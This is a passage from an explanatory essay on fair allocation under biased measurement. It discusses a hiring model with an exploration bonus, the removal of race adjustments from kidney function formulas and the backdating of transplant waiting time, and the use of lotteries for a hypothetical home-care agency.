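| A model that ranked by estimated chance of hiring | 4.2% | 32% |
| A model that added the bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

The first model found people the company would hire, but chose less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the recruiters did. The bonus reversed this but lowered the hiring rate by 5 percentage points. Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews did not clearly decline over the 16 months, which suggests that they did well enough for the model to keep choosing them.

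The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company had not interviewed many of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred these people's outcomes from those of similar applicants whom the company had interviewed. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had seen important information that was missing from the data. There is little sign of this, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and the strict recruiters did not choose better people than the lenient ones. Success here means that the company offered someone a job and the person accepted, which may not be the same as doing the job well.

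When the model with the bonus could not see race, ethnicity or gender, the Black and Hispanic share was 14%, still higher than under the recruiters. Li and colleagues also tried a quota that matched the racial mix of the applicants, but only about 10% of the people it selected were likely to be hired. They attribute this low rate to applying the quota to batches of only 100 applications, which forced the model to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch, however strong the candidates were. A quota that covered a whole year might do better.

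The applicants' quality changed little in the real data, so the models had little to learn. In simulations where it did change, Li and colleagues found that the model with the bonus learned about the changes more effectively.

Whether this would work in home care depends on why the agency is uncertain. If it has seen too few B applicants to know how their answers relate to their needs, giving some of them places and checking the results would help. If the form is badly translated, the agency could serve thousands of B applicants and still learn only that the form is right seven times in ten. To check the results, the agency would have to visit people after they received care and measure how much they benefited, which an agency that only allocates places may never do.

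### Restoring lost waiting time

The US kidney transplant system has tried to compensate people for a group-based error. Patients can start building up waiting time for a deceased donor's kidney when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or less. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years, the standard formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, by 16% in the version published in 2009.

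In the studies behind the formulas, Black participants had more creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The researchers attributed this to differences in muscle mass, on weak evidence. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the adjustment received an estimate of about 21, and so could not yet start building up waiting time.

In September 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new formula that did not use race. The national transplant network banned race-based formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients who would have qualified sooner and apply to backdate their waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had regained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, according to the United Network for Organ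 Sharing, which ran the system.

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new formula, tested it on people whose kidney function had been measured directly. For Black participants, the typical error went from 3.7 units too high with the old formula to 3.6 units too low with the new one. For everyone else, it grew from 0.5 to 3.9 units too high. Formulas that also used a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and left a smaller difference between the groups.

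The race adjustment raised every Black patient's estimate by the same percentage, however good the test was, so hospitals could recalculate the results from the same blood tests and find the date on which each person should have qualified. The home-care discount, by contrast, arose from doubt about individual applicants. The agency's records do not contain the missing information about B applicants, so it cannot tell which of those it refused had high need.

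Once it had a better form, the agency could still do something similar by reassessing the B applicants who were still waiting and backdating the priority of those with high need to their first application. This would not help people who had moved into a nursing home or died in the meantime. As with kidneys, it would also move other people down the list.

### What better-measured applicants lose

All the remedies except extra funding take places from A applicants, who did nothing to make the form work badly for B. An A applicant with a need of 2 has a 94% chance of a place under the plain ranking, 87% if B gets a better form, and 72% under Equal-Opportunity Ranking. The drop to 87% is easier to justify, because the A applicant would never have had a higher chance if the form had worked equally well for both groups from the start. The further drop to 72% means that someone with a strong claim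 loses part of their chance because the agency cannot identify equally needy people in another group.

The agency could avoid this by paying for more places. It would need about 19% more to raise B's selection rate to 10% without refusing any more A applicants. If a better form costs less than that, the agency has little reason to buy places instead, except while it produces the form.

Applicants may also object that a lottery refuses people for no reason. Singh and colleagues reply that choosing a student with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, even though choosing the higher grade is easier to defend. This is a good answer when applicants are nearly equal, but not when the agency has clear evidence that one person needs the place much more. It is also hard to tell from a single decision whether the choice was random, which is one reason to hold the draw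 in public, as the Swiss funder does with a glass jar. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal trials, because a court should judge each defendant on the facts of the case and not in comparison with others.

### Doubts that a lottery cannot settle

Lotteries are less useful when the same unknown fact decides every case. Suppose 100 members of the religious community each compete with someone who certainly wants companionship visits, and there is a 60% chance that all the members want them too and a 40% chance that none do. About 50 members should get visits if they want them, and none if they don't. If the agency holds a separate draw for each pair, with the odds that Singh and colleagues recommend, about 30 members get visits. That is 20 too few if members want visits and 30 too many if they don't.

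The agency could instead make a single draw to decide whether to treat all members as wanting company. It would then have a 52% chance of treating the community correctly and a 48% chance of being wrong about everyone, whereas separate draws limit the size of the mistake. Neither method gives the agency more information about what members want.

An upper-confidence bonus is especially useful here because a few trial visits could settle the question for the whole community. But it works only if someone can observe the result. Treating an injured crab shows whether the injury heals, but not whether the crab felt relief. If nobody can tell whether a treatment helped, the bonus never fades, so it becomes a permanent preference for uncertain claimants.
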